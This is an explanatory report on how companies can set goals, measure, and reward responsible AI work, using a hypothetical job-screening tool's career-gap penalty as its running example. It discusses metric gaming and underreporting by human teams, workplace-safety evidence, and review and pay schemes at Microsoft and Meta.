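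- By September 30, the team has run the same test for all eight types of job that customers fill with the tool. So far it has tested only nursing.
- By September 30, trained readers have judged 3,000 applications, half of them from people with career gaps, and produced a first estimate of wrongful rejections.
- Throughout the quarter, the software misses a license in no more than 2 of 200 oddly formatted files.

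The product manager owns this OKR, and its budget includes five weeks of the lead data scientist's time and 100 hours of reading. The budget belongs in the plan because, in several workshops that Deng and colleagues reviewed, practitioners such as user researchers and product managers had underestimated the resources that fairness testing needs.

The key results include an outcome, a coverage target, an activity and a guardrail. The measurement of wrongful rejections has no target yet. If a third of the applicants are qualified, the estimate will be accurate only to within about 4 percentage points, but that is enough to detect a very large problem and plan a better study. The team can also use the measurement to check the paired test, since a one-point penalty may still keep some applicants from getting an interview.

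The company should treat the July 15 result as a commitment and report it separately. If the team missed it completely but fully achieved the other three, its average score would be 0.75, above the 0.7 that Google considers a good quarter. The growth OKR also needs its own guardrail, such as a rule that no new employer gets the ranking while the penalty is above 2 points. The sales staff would then have a reason to ask how the retraining is going.

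The objective doesn't use the word "fairness", which may help. One ethics worker whom Ali and colleagues interviewed rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" to product teams and instead offered to help them make a better product. A hospital short of nurses would certainly want to stop losing good ones. This approach works less well for harms that customers don't notice or don't mind. An objective for those harms has to name the people affected.

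### Who should own the objective

A product team has the strongest claim to own an objective because it controls the schedule and understands the model. Ali and colleagues' interviewees said some product teams regarded ethics as "somebody else's problem" and tried to hand all of it to the ethics staff, even when only the product team knew the model well enough. If a central team owned the career-gap target, it would be accountable for a score it could not change without the product team's engineers.

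Leaving everything to the product team has drawbacks too. The team would choose the test, run it and report the result, with a launch depending on the outcome. It might also lack the expertise. Deng and colleagues describe a few studies in regulated fields, including finance, human resources and healthcare, where organizations made fairness testing a formal requirement but seldom assigned anyone qualified to do it. A team objective would have the same weakness if nobody qualified were assigned to it.

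Central teams are usually small and often unknown to the people they should help. The director who told Ali and colleagues that he had never needed his company's fairness team also argued, reasonably, that small teams could not keep auditing all the company's products. When the researchers asked ten product managers they knew at large technology companies about this work, only one of the six who replied had heard of a responsible AI or AI ethics team at their company. The check was small and informal, but it suggests that product staff may not know a central team's objectives.

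Both teams should therefore have a part, but a jointly owned objective can easily become one that nobody works on. Rakova and colleagues found that responsible AI work fell through the cracks when roles were uncertain. Of their 26 interviewees, 11 did it as volunteers, outside their official jobs. The screening company can avoid this by giving each team only the results it controls:

- The product team owns the career-gap penalty and the deadline for reducing it.
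- The central team owns the test. It prepares new pairs that the engineers haven't seen, checks the calculation and delivers results within five working days.
- The product manager answers for the objective as a whole and reports both teams' results to the executive who approved the limit.

This division lets everyone see which team was late, so the product team can't use a late test as an excuse. It also keeps the central team from scoring well merely by finding problems. A company too small for a central team could ask an engineer from another product to prepare the pairs, since that person won't have trained the model, despite not being an expert.

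Frequent reorganizations can still undo the arrangement. An informal promise to fix the career-gap penalty may last only as long as the two people who made it keep their jobs. The intern who had three bosses in three months told Ali and colleagues that he couldn't get the institutional knowledge he needed to avoid repeating earlier projects. He thought the company was treating its structure like a product, making small changes to see whether its metrics improved. Some of the trainers whom Madaio and colleagues interviewed had seen their teams moved or laid off, and one said that creating educational resources was "not my job anymore".

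A written OKR offers some protection, especially if the company attaches it to the product and keeps it with the test data and past results. Whoever takes over the screening tool then inherits the 2-point limit and the July deadline. The new manager may have good reasons to change them, but doing so should require the same approval as any other change to a commitment.

### Documentation as a performance indicator

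Some companies may already measure part of this work continuously. Deng and colleagues report that some practitioners' KPIs now include high-quality documentation for ongoing model evaluation, which motivates them to keep up this laborious task. This would be a notable change from before 2023, when studies often found that practitioners kept no such records or only patchy ones, and had little incentive to do better.

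The review cites two studies for this finding, but neither appears to support it. Bhattacharya and colleagues' experiment with the diabetes data tested a data-correction tool with healthcare workers recruited online and did not examine how companies evaluate their staff. Madaio and colleagues' interview study covers how people learn about responsible AI at work and the organizational pressures on training. Deng and colleagues may have attached the wrong references to a genuine finding. Until someone identifies the right ones, the finding is weak evidence that companies use such KPIs, and weaker evidence that the KPIs work.

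The review has better evidence of a broader change in documentation. Several recent studies describe practitioners who keep structured records of model evaluations, and others who maintain internal databases of failures and problems reported by users. The review also cites a 2024 study by Akbarighatar, who found that organizations had begun to set explicit goals for making their models transparent and explainable. But standards still differ between teams, ownership is often unclear, and models can change faster than anyone updates the records.

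A documentation KPI is most useful if it measures whether someone else can use the records. Each quarter, the screening company could pick three test reports at random and give them to an engineer from another team. A report passes if she can use it to repeat the career-gap test and get nearly the same penalty. Counting completed reports would take less work, but it would include reports that don't explain how the team built its pairs.

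## How measured goals distort behavior and how to limit it

An engineer whose KPI is the number of finished test reports can raise that number by writing shorter reports. Economists have long studied this problem in jobs where only part of the work is easy to count.

### A worker with two tasks

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models an employee who divides her effort among several tasks. One of its examples is teaching. Critics argue that teachers paid according to test scores may drill basic skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which standardized tests don't measure. In 1989, a teacher in South Carolina was caught giving her students answers to a statewide test to improve her performance rating.

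For an engineer on the screening tool, the two tasks could be shipping features and checking them for harm. The model then needs these symbols:

- t₁ and t₂ are the hours she spends on shipping and checking.
- B(t₁, t₂) is the value of her work to the company.
- C(t₁ + t₂) is what the effort costs her personally, in dollars. It depends only on her total hours, so she finds both tasks equally tiring.
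- α₁ and α₂ are her bonuses for each hour's worth of measured shipping and checking, on top of a fixed salary.
- σ₁² and σ₂² are the variances of the errors in measuring the two tasks.
- r is her aversion to risk.

She chooses her hours to maximize her expected bonus minus the cost of her effort:

α₁t₁ + α₂t₂ − C(t₁ + t₂)

Suppose she moves one hour from checking to shipping. Her total hours stay the same, so C doesn't change, but her expected bonus changes by α₁ − α₂. If shipping pays more, she gains from every hour she moves and ends up doing no checking. She will do both tasks only if α₁ = α₂. If the company can't measure checking, α₂ is zero, so α₁ must be zero too, and the company should pay her a plain salary even if it can measure shipping perfectly.

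A salary gets work done in this model because Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy working up to a point. Up to that point, the engineer doesn't mind how she divides her time, so she divides it as the company wishes.

The company can often measure checking, but only roughly. Equal bonuses would then keep her doing both tasks, but her income would depend partly on measurement errors. That risk costs her ½r(α₁²σ₁² + α₂²σ₂²), which the company has to offset with a higher salary. Because the two bonuses must stay equal, a noisy measure of checking is a reason to lower both.

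### A numerical case

Suppose the engineer is happy to work 40 hours a week, and longer hours cost her 2(T − 40)² dollars, where T is her total hours. An hour of shipping is worth $50 to the company. Checking is worth $400 × √t₂, where t₂ is the hours she spends on it, so the first few hours are worth the most. The best division of 40 hours is 24 for shipping and 16 for checking. Her risk aversion r is 0.01, and the measurement errors have a standard deviation of 5 hours for shipping and 15 for checking.

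| Weekly pay scheme | Shipping hours | Checking hours | Value of the work | Value minus her costs of effort and risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salary only | 24 | 16 | $2,800 | $2,800 |
| $20 per hour of shipping | 45 | 0 | $2,250 | $2,150 |
| $20 per hour of either task | 29 | 16 | $3,050 | $2,500 |
| $4.55 per hour of either task | 25.1 | 16 | $2,857 | $2,828 |

The bonus payments don't appear in the last column because they only move money from the company to the engineer. With the shipping bonus, she works five more hours and produces $550 less value.

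The best equal bonus is 50 / [1 + 4r(σ₁² + σ₂²)], where 4 is the rate at which each extra hour becomes more unpleasant. With these numbers, it is 50/11, or $4.55. If the company could measure checking as accurately as shipping, it would rise to 50/3, or $16.67.

In this example, even a tiny shipping bonus ends all checking, because the tasks compete hour for hour. Holmstrom and Milgrom also give a more general formula for the shipping bonus when checking goes unmeasured but she still does some of it:

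α₁ = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ₁²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

B₁ is the value of one more hour of shipping, and B₂ is the value of one more hour of checking. The double subscripts on C denote second derivatives, and C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of checking she drops for each additional hour of shipping. Suppose an hour of shipping is worth $50 and an hour of checking is worth $100. If an hour of shipping displaces half an hour of checking, the numerator is 50 − 100 × 0.5 = 0, and the best bonus is zero. If it displaces only a tenth of an hour, the numerator is 40 and a bonus makes sense. If automated fairness tests also help her ship faster, for example, the ratio can be negative, and rewarding shipping would then encourage checking.

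A company can also limit distortion without changing pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that employers often restrict competing activities when they can't measure performance well. A launch gate works similarly, because an engineer earns little from a feature the gate stops. Under their model, companies also do better by giving the easily measured tasks to one person, with strong bonuses, and the others to a colleague with weaker ones. For AI products, however, this could leave the checking to someone who doesn't know the AI model well.

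### Goodhart's law and three ways to game a fairness goal

In the two-task model, the measure of shipping stays accurate while checking suffers. Goodhart's law describes how the measure itself can fail. In a 1975 work on monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone uses it for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. For example, the screening team could train its model on the same 500 paired applications that it uses to test the career-gap penalty. The measured penalty would fall, but an applicant who described her gap in different words might still get a low score.

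A goal that counts completed impact assessments encourages people to fill in forms without thinking. But in the review by Deng and colleagues, the practitioners who worried about box-ticking blamed a lack of time and staff, so removing the target would not by itself improve the assessments.

A team that chooses its own fairness measure can pick one that its model passes, as some practitioners did in the 2023 study described earlier. Suppose a biased model has a 30 percent chance of passing any one measure. If the team tries ten independent measures, the chance that the model passes at least one is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97 percent. Real fairness measures overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but still much higher than with one measure chosen in advance. Teams may do this without intending to cheat. In a 2020 study that Deng and colleagues cite, data scientists put too much trust in charts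 they did not fully understand and explained away suspicious model behavior.

The most damaging distortion is probably underreporting. If the screening team's goal is to have fewer than five open fairness problems, it can meet the goal by fixing problems or by no longer recording them, and its manager sees the same number either way. There is little direct evidence on AI teams, but researchers have studied a closely related problem in workplace safety, where some employers reward low injury counts.

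### Evidence from workplace safety

In March 2005, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers and injured 180. The refinery had tied workers' bonuses to low rates of injury and illness, and an independent panel later found that workers feared reprisals for reporting risky conditions. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) opens its 2012 report *Workplace Safety and Health* with this case. The case doesn't prove that the bonuses kept workers quiet, and the GAO found little research that could settle the question.

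The GAO reviewed 26 studies published from 2001 to 2011. Six evaluated safety incentives, and two of those tested the effect on injury reporting and found none. One of the two examined rewards for safe behavior. The other examined rewards for low injury rates, but it surveyed nurses in two states about their perceptions rather than using injury records. Three more studies found that injury rates fell under incentive programs, but their results couldn't show how much of the drop was due to injuries going unreported.

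The GAO also interviewed more than 50 experts and officials. Several thought rewards for low injury rates could discourage reporting, especially when an injury was easy to hide or would disqualify a whole team from a prize. The GAO estimated from a survey that 22 percent of US manufacturers had such rewards in 2010. The figure was 38 percent among contract manufacturers whose potential customers had asked for their injury rates and 13 percent among those that had not been asked. An AI company could face similar pressure if its customers asked how many fairness problems it had found.

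*Safety, Incentives, and the Reporting of Work-Related Injuries Among Union Carpenters* (Lipscomb, Nolan and colleagues, 2013) reports an anonymous survey of 1,020 apprentice carpenters in and around Chicago and St. Louis. Where employers disciplined injured workers, 24 percent of apprentices said injuries were reported always or most of the time, compared with 48 percent elsewhere. But where individual workers were rewarded for having no injuries, the figure was 56 percent, compared with 45 percent elsewhere. Group rewards showed a similar pattern, and rewards for supervisors made no difference.

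These results count against a simple claim that bonuses cause underreporting. But contractors that offer prizes may also take safety more seriously in other ways, which would hide any harm the prizes did. Some apprentices did describe bonuses discouraging reports, and one quoted the attitude on sites with crew bonuses as "Don't report it and we'll get a bonus at 100 days." The evidence on discipline is stronger, although only about 70 apprentices worked under a disciplinary policy and all the answers were impressions of what coworkers did.

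Wuellner and Bonauto (2014), in *Exploring the Relationship Between Employer Recordkeeping and Underreporting in the BLS Survey*, compared the injuries that employers in Washington State had reported to a federal survey with workers' compensation claims. They then interviewed the record keepers at 110 workplaces. Forty-two workplaces had left out at least one claim that belonged in the survey. Of these, 33 percent used injury data to judge the performance of supervisors or record keepers, compared with 13 percent of workplaces with complete reports.

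This difference was statistically significant, but it doesn't establish a cause. Workplaces with missing claims were also more likely to run several shifts, which could make injuries harder to track. Many record keepers also misunderstood the rules, but this was about as common at workplaces with complete reports. Still, the findings are especially relevant to a product manager who keeps her team's list of fairness problems and whose performance review depends on how short that list is.

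Workers also leave injuries and illnesses unreported for reasons unrelated to bonuses. Kyung, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Underreporting of workers’ injuries or illnesses and contributing factors*, reviewed 20 American studies, in which 20 to 91 percent of workers had not reported an injury or illness. The range is wide partly because the studies measured different things. The highest figure is the share of nursing home workers with back pain who did not file a compensation claim. Workers often feared the consequences, found reporting too much trouble or considered the injury a normal part of the job. A fairness reporting system could face all these obstacles even without a target attached to it.

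The studies support a warning against punishment and against judging people by the problems they record. The case against bonuses for low counts rests more on expert opinion and the obvious motive to underreport than on measured effects. Underreporting may also be harder for AI companies to detect, because a rejected job applicant usually can't tell that the software made a mistake, whereas an injured carpenter knows he is hurt and can file a claim.

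### The case for measuring anyway

In the two-task model, a plain salary beats a bonus for shipping alone. This supports the case against measurement only if the company stops rewarding shipping, and few product companies would, because promotions, launch dates and revenue goals already favor it. If the company keeps rewarding shipping and leaves fairness work unmeasured, the model predicts the second row of the table, where nobody does any checking. Many studies find that responsible AI work loses out to other development work, which is consistent with this prediction, though they don't isolate measurement as the cause.

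If the company keeps its $20 shipping bonus, adding an equal bonus for checking raises the net value from $2,150 to $2,500, even with a very noisy measure. Removing both bonuses would raise it further, to $2,800. The critic is therefore right if the company can weaken its rewards for shipping; otherwise, the advocate of measurement is right.

This calculation assumes that the measure of checking is noisy but that engineers don't game it. If an engineer can get credit for an hour of checking by spending five minutes pasting text into a form, engineers will mostly respond to the bonus by filling in forms. A company therefore needs to know how easily its teams can raise the score without doing the work. It can find out by having someone outside the team repeat a sample of the checks before and after the score becomes a target. If scores improve but the repeated checks find as many problems as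 before, the target has mostly changed the paperwork rather than the checking.

An experiment would give a clearer answer. The company could give a fairness target to a randomly chosen half of its product teams and have outside testers spend equal time looking for problems in each team's product. If testers found fewer serious problems in the products of teams with targets, that would be evidence in favor of measurement. The company should also track what those teams neglect, such as privacy or accessibility, because a fairness target could take time from work that nobody measures.

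### Remedies and their limits

The most direct remedy for underreporting is to reward people for finding problems. Insurance Journal's *Do Safety Incentives Discourage Reporting of Job Injuries?* (2012) quotes advice from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, to reward activities such as identifying hazards and helping to investigate "near misses". OSHA's suggestions included T-shirts for safety committee members and small rewards for ideas. Few employers seem to have done this. Wuellner, Bonauto and colleagues (2014), in *SOII Undercount Research*, surveyed 701 workplaces in Washington State and estimated that 7 percent had safety incentives. Of those, 29 percent based the reward on whether anyone got hurt, and only 3 percent on finding or fixing hazards.

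If the screening company pays for each report, a team may log the career-gap problem eight times, once for each type of job. Paying only for confirmed problems prevents this but discourages people from raising doubts they can't yet prove. A small reward for any specific, good-faith report is a reasonable compromise. The company should also stop treating a rising number of reports as a failure, because people may have become more willing to speak up. Given the results for carpenters, removing penalties for bad news may matter more than adding prizes.

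The company could also pair metrics so that gaming one worsens the other. For example, it could track both the number of open fairness problems and the number that applicants and customers report after launch. A team that hides a problem to lower the first number then risks raising the second. But applicants rarely know why they were rejected, so the second number could stay low for years.

Independent sampling can show whether a team solved the problems it marked as closed. Suppose the screening team closes 200 items in a year and an engineer from another product reopens 20 at random. She has about an 89 percent chance of finding at least one false closure if 20 of the 200 were false, but only about a 35 percent chance if four were. The company should therefore always reopen the most serious items and sample the rest. But a sample of closed items can't include problems that nobody recorded.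 To find those, the company needs a separate source, as Wuellner and Bonauto had in the compensation claims. It could use applicants' complaints or the notes of a tester who hasn't seen the team's list.

Rotating the tests, as the sample OKR does with its new set of 500 pairs, makes it harder to tune a model to them. But a new set can be easier or harder than the old one. If the penalty rises from 1.8 to 2.3 points, the model may have become worse, or the new applications may contain more difficult cases. Running both sets on the same version of the model would distinguish between these explanations, though it takes extra time. If the same person writes every set, the sets may all omit the same kinds of career gap.

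A reviewer can also write a short assessment, perhaps half a page, of what the metrics leave out and whether the team's work has made the product safer. This gives credit for work that no metric would record, such as talking a customer out of a harmful use. But reviewers disagree, some favor people they like, and a language model can now write a convincing half page in seconds. The company can ask that each assessment include at least one specific case that another person could check. It should also choose a reviewer who doesn't report to the product manager, since few people will write something that could cost their own boss a bonus.

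## Adding responsible AI to performance reviews, promotion and pay

Half a page of praise for an engineer's fairness work does little for her career if the managers who set her rating have no criterion that covers it. Companies can add one in several ways, but the best-documented schemes reward security, progress on social problems in general or, most recently, the use of AI, rather than responsible AI specifically.

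### Volunteers without credit in 2019

The study by Rakova and colleagues shows how reviews treated responsible AI work before most companies had staff for it. In late 2019, the researchers interviewed 26 people, 21 of them in the United States, at 19 organizations. The interviewees included product managers, engineers, lawyers and policy staff, but nobody who only did research. The researchers asked what each company's pay system was meant to encourage and, separately, what it actually encouraged.

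Of the 26 interviewees, 15 had official responsible AI roles and 11 were volunteers, and 14 worked alone. One interviewee said many volunteers had trouble fitting the work into their performance evaluations. In several cases, volunteers investigated possible bias in models close to deployment, and the company set up a full-time team only after seeing their results. Some of these volunteers risked their careers to do this work.

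Interviewees most often said their companies judged them on work that brought in revenue. Those on product teams often had to express their results as clicks, new users or customers retained, and these measures did not always fit their work. Companies also tended to reward complex technical solutions, whether or not a problem needed one. Suppose an engineer persuades the screening company to replace its AI tool with a web form that asks about licenses and night shifts. She has prevented most of the harms in the impact assessment, but a promotion committee that rewards complexity would give her little credit for it.

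A few organizations rewarded internal teaching or taking risks for the public good, and a small number of interviewees had responsible AI work in their paid job descriptions. Asked about an ideal future, interviewees hoped that product teams' KPIs would include responsible AI and that reviews would count qualitative work. The 11 volunteers' experience shows that a company could benefit from this work without having any way to reward it. We can't infer from them how common volunteering was in the industry, because the researchers found participants partly through other participants.

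Later research suggests that this has only partly changed. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Putting Responsible AI Into Practice* draws on interviews with 24 practitioners, most of whom said their companies mainly reacted to outside pressure, partly because they lacked measures of success. It uses the same three stages as Rakova and colleagues (prevalent, emerging and aspirational), so it may not be fully independent of their work. In 2022, Ali and colleagues' interviewees still thought that someone who delayed a launch could miss out on a promotion. The specialists Deng and colleagues describe will presumably get credit for fairness work because it is their job, but an engineer who does it alongside her main job may be no better off than the volunteers of 2019.

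### Five forms of reward

| Form | Whom it reaches | How someone would judge it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written goal for every employee | All staff, including those who never touch a model | The manager compares the goal with what the employee did | People choose easy goals, such as taking a course |
| Criterion in the job ladder | Everyone in the listed roles, especially those seeking promotion | Managers compare examples of the employee's decisions with the standard for that level | Managers may ignore it in calibration |
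| Credit for reviewing other teams' products | Part-time reviewers and volunteers | The manager asks someone outside the reviewed team how good the work was | The reviewer's own manager loses her time |
| Company bonus factor | Everyone in the bonus plan | A board committee sets one percentage for the whole company | One person's work hardly affects it |
| Executive pay | A handful of top managers | The board scores each executive | Stock awards are usually worth far more |

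A job ladder is a written description of what a company expects at each level of a job. For a product team, it is probably the best place to start adding responsible AI, because promotion committees already use it and the company can set higher expectations for senior engineers than for new ones. Requiring every employee to set a responsible AI goal shows more clearly that the company considers it a priority, but an accountant who has to write a fairness goal will probably write a meaningless one.

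Managers need to take particular care when crediting people for reviewing other teams' products. Suppose an engineer from another product spends 40 hours preparing new application pairs for the screening team. Her own manager sees a week of lost work, and the screening team's product manager would probably write her a warmer reference if she had found nothing wrong. The central responsible AI team is a better source for the reference, and her manager should expect 40 fewer hours of other work from her.

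### A sample criterion

When Microsoft made security part of its reviews in 2024, its instructions told employees to look for security issues and to speak up when they found them, according to HR Grapevine (2024). Both instructions carry over well to responsible AI. A criterion for engineers and product managers at the screening company might be:

*Finds out whom the product could harm, reports the results even when they are unwelcome, and gets serious problems to someone who can act on them before launch.*

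| Rating | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Below expectations | Skipped a required test, or hid a bad result |
| Meets expectations | Ran the agreed tests on time, recorded every result, and took each serious problem to the person with authority to decide |
| Above expectations | Found a serious problem that the agreed tests missed, or built a test that other teams now use |

The employee would provide two or three dated pieces of evidence, such as a report on a test that a colleague has successfully repeated, a design change with before-and-after figures, or a written objection and the reply. Courses attended, the number of reports filed and an absence of complaints would not count.

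The engineer who spent six weeks on career gaps would now have results for her manager to present in calibration. He could say that she found a 3.1-point penalty the standard tests had missed, that another engineer confirmed it, and that her fix reduced it to 1.4 points. The missed launch date would still be on the record, but the other managers could see what the company got in return.

The criterion's weight matters too. If the company added it as one of eight equal competencies that together make up 40 percent of the rating, it would count for 5 percent. On a five-point scale, scoring two points higher on it would raise the overall rating by 0.1, which would seldom change anyone's bonus. A company that wants the criterion to have more effect can make it a minimum requirement for a top rating or a promotion. People should fail it for skipping tests or hiding results, but never for having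 a product with problems, because penalizing that would give them another reason to keep problems quiet.

### Microsoft's security priority

Microsoft has the best-documented recent scheme of this kind, and it covers both ordinary staff and executives. After examining a major breach, a US government review board called Microsoft's security culture "inadequate", according to Computing's *Microsoft vows to overhaul security, tie executive pay to performance*. Bell (2024), who led Microsoft's security business, then announced an expansion of the company's Secure Future Initiative in *Security above all else* and pledged that part of senior executives' pay would depend on meeting security goals.

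That August, the company extended the policy to everyone. In an internal memo obtained by The Verge and quoted in Slashdot's *Every Microsoft Employee Is Now Being Judged on Their Security Work*, Microsoft told employees to choose "security above all else" when faced with a trade-off. Managers were to treat security work as "a key input" in recommending rewards. According to TechBriefly (2024), the policy combined a basic expectation for all staff with goals specific to each role. Employees discussed their progress in a review called a Connect, generally two or three times a year. GeekWire reported that Microsoft did not specify how much the new priority could affect anyone's pay. Computer Weekly's *Secure Future Initiative reveals Microsoft staff focus* later reported that 50,000 employees had taken part in the company's security academy, though this figure measures activity rather than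 results.

The amounts are public for executives. Microsoft's *2025 Proxy Statement* (2025) explains how the board calculated chief executive Satya Nadella's annual cash bonus for the fiscal year that ended in June 2025. Financial results determined 70 percent of it. The other 30 percent depended equally on three categories: security, which was new that year; products, customers and stakeholders; and culture. The board could score each category from 0 to 200 percent and gave Nadella 140 percent for security, his lowest score of the three.

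Nadella's target bonus was $7.5 million, so security accounted for $750,000 of it, and the score of 140 percent raised this to $1.05 million. But he also had a target stock award of $50 million, which depended on revenue growth in four parts of the business and on Microsoft's stock performance. With his salary, his target pay was about $60 million, and security determined 1.25 percent of that. A bad security score would have caused him some embarrassment and cost him money, but slow growth in cloud revenue would have cost him much more.

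The board's reasons for the score mostly describe effort. They include the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers working on the initiative and help for more than 700 rural hospitals. The board also cited "quantifiable progress" in all six areas of the initiative, but its explanation didn't include the quantities. A similar score for fairness could easily be based on the number of impact assessments completed.

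Reports from December 2025 differ on what remains of the security requirement for ordinary staff. Greenspun (2025) quotes The Verge as reporting that employees no longer had to list exactly what they had done to improve security. People Matters' *Microsoft updates policy, removes DEI from required employee assessment areas* describes a system with fewer goals in which security is the only required priority. Both could be right if employees must still treat security as a priority but no longer have to write a separate account of what they did for it. That would leave more to each manager's judgment in 2026 than the original policy did.

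Security covers only part of responsible AI. It protects a system and its data from attackers, which helps with privacy and some kinds of safety, but the screening tool could resist every attack and still give mothers lower scores. Microsoft's proxy statement describes responsible AI, security and privacy as linked principles, but only security has its own category in executive bonuses. Responsible AI appears among the reasons for three executives' scores. Under culture, the board credited Nadella with promoting "responsible AI innovation and diffusion". It credited Brad Smith, the company's president, with supporting stronger responsible AI practices, and Judson Althoff, who runs the commercial business, with a sharper focus on customers' responsible and secure use of AI.

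That is a modest link between pay and responsible AI, but public examples of anything stronger are hard to find. AI developers publish a lot about how they test models but very little about whether an engineer's performance rating depends on those tests. Some may have internal criteria they don't publish.

Microsoft's earlier diversity goal may be a closer precedent for fairness. The company required all employees to set a diversity-related goal in their annual reviews (Fortune, 2023). It dropped the requirement after about five years, according to Business Chief's *Why is Microsoft Rolling Back its DEI Commitments?*. The Verge linked the change to President Trump's campaign against diversity programs. A fairness criterion could meet the same political pressure, because work on AI fairness also involves comparing how a company treats people of different sexes and ethnicities. A criterion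 that refers to specific product failures, such as rejecting qualified nurses, may be easier to defend.

### Facebook's bonus for social progress

Facebook, now Meta, tried to influence all its staff through a company-wide factor in their bonuses. Until early 2019, it based this factor on six measures, including user growth, sharing by users and product quality. *Facebook's Employee Bonuses Now Hinge on 'Social' Progress* (Lev-Ram, 2019) reported that the company was replacing them with four goals for its nearly 36,000 employees: making progress on the major social issues facing the company, such as misinformation and hate speech; building new experiences; supporting businesses; and communicating better. Facebook gave none of the four a specific weight. Its chief technology officer, Mike Schroepfer, said there was no easy formula for measuring progress and that this would be "our first time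 figuring this out."

Facebook's *Definitive Proxy Statement* (2020) shows how the scheme worked for executives in its first year. The company multiplied an executive's salary for the half-year by a target percentage, an individual performance percentage and a company performance percentage. The four goals affected only the company performance percentage. They had no target levels, and a board committee had full discretion over the percentage, which it set at 110 percent for both halves of 2019.

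Schroepfer's bonus for the first half shows how little the company factor could matter. He received $644,135. With a company factor of 100 percent instead of 110, he would have received about $585,600, or $58,500 less. His individual rating of 200 percent doubled his bonus. The committee's reasons for that rating included his leadership of engineering and the launch of several products, among them two virtual reality headsets. Its reasons for his second-half rating included his guidance of privacy programs, so individual ratings could also reward privacy work.

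An ordinary engineer had even less reason to respond to the company factor, because one person among 36,000 could hardly change it. If she spent a month reducing hate speech instead of finishing a feature, everyone would share any gain in the factor, while her own rating might fall. The main benefit of such a factor is probably that product managers can no longer argue that the company pays people only for growth.

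The goal still exists in a shorter form. Meta (2026) lists "make progress on societal issues related to our business" among four company priorities for 2025, again without weights or target levels. The committee set the company percentage at 115. It said it had considered results across all four priorities, but it cited no specific progress on societal issues. The achievements it cited were revenue growth of 22 percent, the number of daily users, new wearable products, and the rebuilding of Meta's AI program with newly hired staff.

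Executives' bonuses now depend only on this company percentage, no longer on an individual rating. For Susan Li, the chief financial officer, a change of ten points would have been worth about $198,000. Her stock award that year had an initial value of $20 million and required only that she stay at the company. *Meta's New Executive Pay Plan Ties Nearly $1 Billion to Stock Performance* (Chen) describes a newer plan that adds large awards for top executives, tied to ambitious targets for Meta's market value.

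Proxy Impact's *Report on the Feasibility of Linking Child Safety Improvements to Executive Compensation* (2026) argued for a shareholder proposal at Meta's May 2026 annual meeting that asked the board to study whether executive pay could depend on child safety. Two months before the meeting, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading users about safety, and a Los Angeles jury had found it negligent in designing platforms harmful to young people. The proposal's supporters, who held more than $800 million of Meta stock, pointed out that the pay plan had no specific, measurable condition for child safety. The board replied that the plan already supported the company's priorities and that its compensation committee was best placed to design it.

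The supporters are right that a goal without a weight or a target commits the board to nothing. But they still need a good measure, and their own evidence shows how hard it is to find one. According to Proxy Impact, Meta's move to end-to-end encryption reduced its reports of child sexual abuse material by 6.9 million in a year. A bonus for fewer reports would have rewarded that drop, even if just as many children were being abused.

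### Rewards for shipping and for using AI

Even with a criterion for responsible AI, employees have stronger incentives to produce visible output. In January, Fortune (2026) reported that corporate staff at Amazon are asked under a new review system to list three to five accomplishments that reflect their best work. A feature launch fits such a list more easily than a decision not to launch. Under Meta's 2026 system, an engineer with a base bonus of $20,000 would get $40,000 in the top category and $23,000 in the next. If she spent six weeks on responsible AI checks while her colleagues won top ratings for features, she could end up in the lower category and receive $17,000 less.

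Since late 2025, some companies have also rated employees on their use of AI. HR Grapevine's *Meta to formally review employees' AI performance from 2026* (2025) reported on a memo that made "AI-driven impact" a core expectation for Meta's staff. Rumage (2026) found that by March more companies were adding AI use to their reviews, and that some also expected employees to show judgment and accountability in using it. Companies could build on these expectations to include responsible AI in reviews, but the expectations concern how carefully an engineer checks AI-generated code, rather than how her product treats job applicants.

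Many companies counted the tokens their employees used, the small pieces of text that AI models process, and employees soon learned to raise the count. Fortune (2026) reported in April that a Meta employee had built a leaderboard of the top 250 users, with titles such as "Token Legend". In May, Fortune (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Amazon employees were giving an internal AI tool trivial tasks to climb a similar leaderboard, though it wasn't clear that their position affected their pay. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* described an app at Salesforce that showed engineers the minimum they should spend on AI tools, which in one week was $100 on one tool and $70 on another. An engineer at another company, who was new there and worried about job security, was deliberately using far more tokens than necessary.

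Meta changed course within a year, telling employees in September 2026 that their ratings would no longer depend on how much they used AI, according to WIRED. Under the new guidance, results "can be supported by AI or other means," Gizmodo reported. About two dozen employees had sued in July, alleging that Meta's May layoffs penalized people on medical or parental leave, who could not build up AI use while away. Meta denies this, and a spokesperson said the company never used labels such as "AI Native" to evaluate performance (Drecksler, 2026).

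These policies could easily discourage fairness work, though probably not by design. For example, an engineer who spends a week reading rejected applications uses hardly any tokens. The episode also shows that a large company can add a criterion to its reviews within months when its leaders want one, so the lack of one for responsible AI is unlikely to be a purely administrative problem.

### Crediting a harm that never happened

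If the engineer fixes the career-gap penalty before launch, no applicant will thank her. To give her credit, a manager has to estimate what would have happened without her, which software sometimes makes possible. The company can keep the old version of the model and run the first month's real applications through both versions. Suppose the new version passes 130 applicants whom the old one would have rejected, and nursing managers judge 40 of them qualified. Suppose it also rejects 15 qualified applicants whom the old one would have passed. Her work then helped a net 25 qualified people in one month.

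This won't work for a product the company decided not to build, or for a rare disaster. In those cases, the manager should judge the decision by what the employee knew at the time. Suppose she recommends a delay that costs $200,000 because she sees a one-in-five chance of harm that the company values at $2 million. The expected harm is $400,000, so the delay is justified. But four times out of five, nothing would have happened without the delay, and her colleagues will remember it as pointless.

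Her manager also can't judge her quickly from her record. If her warnings are right one time in five, there is still a 33 percent chance that her first five will all be wrong. A manager who marks her down as an alarmist after five warnings may be punishing her for bad luck. He can instead assess whether she tested her concern, gave a realistic probability and suggested the cheapest adequate fix.

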